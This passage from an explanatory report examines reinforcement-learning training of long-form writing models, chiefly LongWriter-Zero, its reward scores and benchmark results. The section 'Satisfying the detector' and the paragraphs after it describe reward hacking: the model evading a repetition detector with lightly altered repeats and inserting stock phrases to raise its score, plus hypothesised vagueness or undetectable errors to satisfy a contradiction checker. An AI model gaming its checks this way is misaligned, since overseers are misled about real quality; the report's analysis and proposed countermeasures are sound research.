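Training could make a model less prone to the faults without the cost of checking every text. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *LongWriter-Zero*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several texts for each prompt and training makes those with higher scores more likely. They started from Qwen2.5-32B and combined three scores:

- The length score is highest when the text is within 10% of any length the user specifies. A text half as long as the lower limit gets half the score.
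- The writing score comes from a model trained on people's preferences between texts.
- The format score checks the structure of the output and penalizes repeated content, including passages with similar meaning.

Without the penalty, a model could reach the required length by writing nearly identical paragraphs. The program puts the three scores on the same scale before averaging them, so that none dominates.

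LongWriter-Zero averaged 8.69 out of 10 on WritingBench, a test of writing quality. The same starting model scored 8.08 when trained on examples of long texts instead. Human annotators also generally preferred LongWriter-Zero to two larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B.

The penalty on repetition may have contributed little to this improvement. One version of the model was trained with all three scores but did not write a plan first and had no additional pretraining on books and articles. It scored 8.04, slightly below the model that learned from examples. Planning and the additional pretraining raised the score to 8.69. Wu and colleagues did not report a version without the penalty, so its separate effect is unknown.

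The training did not produce unusually consistent stories either. In the tests by Li and colleagues, LongWriter-Zero had a higher CED than Qwen3-32B, a newer general model of the same size. One of the LongWriter-Zero stories that Wu and colleagues chose to showcase contradicts itself within 400 words. The narrator remembers a childhood spent in a rocking chair while their mother hummed lullabies, but in the next paragraph the mother died giving birth to the narrator. The user had asked for clear logic, and the model's plan included a check for logical inconsistencies.

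### Satisfying the detector

Reinforcement learning trains a model to do whatever raises its score, whether or not the text improves. Wu and colleagues penalized overlapping sentences and repeated word sequences during training, but their model sometimes reached the required length by repeating passages with small changes, which made the repetition harder to detect. It also learned to open with stock phrases such as "Early morning" and to insert sophisticated-sounding terms, because these raised its writing score. A stricter repetition detector reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

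A repetition penalty can also be too strict. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), which trains small models to reason, describes a simple method that penalizes each sentence once for every earlier sentence it closely resembles. Ten similar sentences would receive 0 + 1 + … + 9 = 45 penalties. The total can grow with the square of the length, so long answers may get far more penalties than they deserve. The paper's own method avoids this by counting only sentences it identifies as genuine repeats.

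Penalizing length is simpler but less precise. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a length penalty to discourage redundancy while training models to write accurate long answers. If the maximum were 1,000 tokens and the penalty began at 800, an answer of 900 tokens would lose half a point and any answer over 1,000 would lose a full point. An answer full of useful detail would lose as much as a padded one of the same length. The method also separately rewards general quality, to keep training from making the text less readable.

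Training against contradictions could encourage vagueness in a similar way. Suppose each specific detail in a story has a 2% chance of causing a contradiction that the detector reports. A story with 50 details would average one reported error, and cutting the details to ten would lower that average to 0.2. A model could therefore avoid 80% of its reported errors by leaving out most names, dates and numbers, without getting any better at keeping track of them. Removing contradictions did make the descriptions of Freeman and Chapais vaguer, although this happened through editing, not training.

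A model could also learn to make errors that the detector misses. ConStory-Checker detected 55% of the errors planted to test it. If training removed only the errors it can detect, stories that would have had 100 such errors would still have 45, but their CED would be zero.

Researchers could look for hidden errors by scoring the texts with a second detector not used in training. To check for vagueness, they could count the names, dates and quantities per 1,000 words before and after. This count would have shown the loss of Chapais's dates, which the informativeness score of Mündler and colleagues could not.
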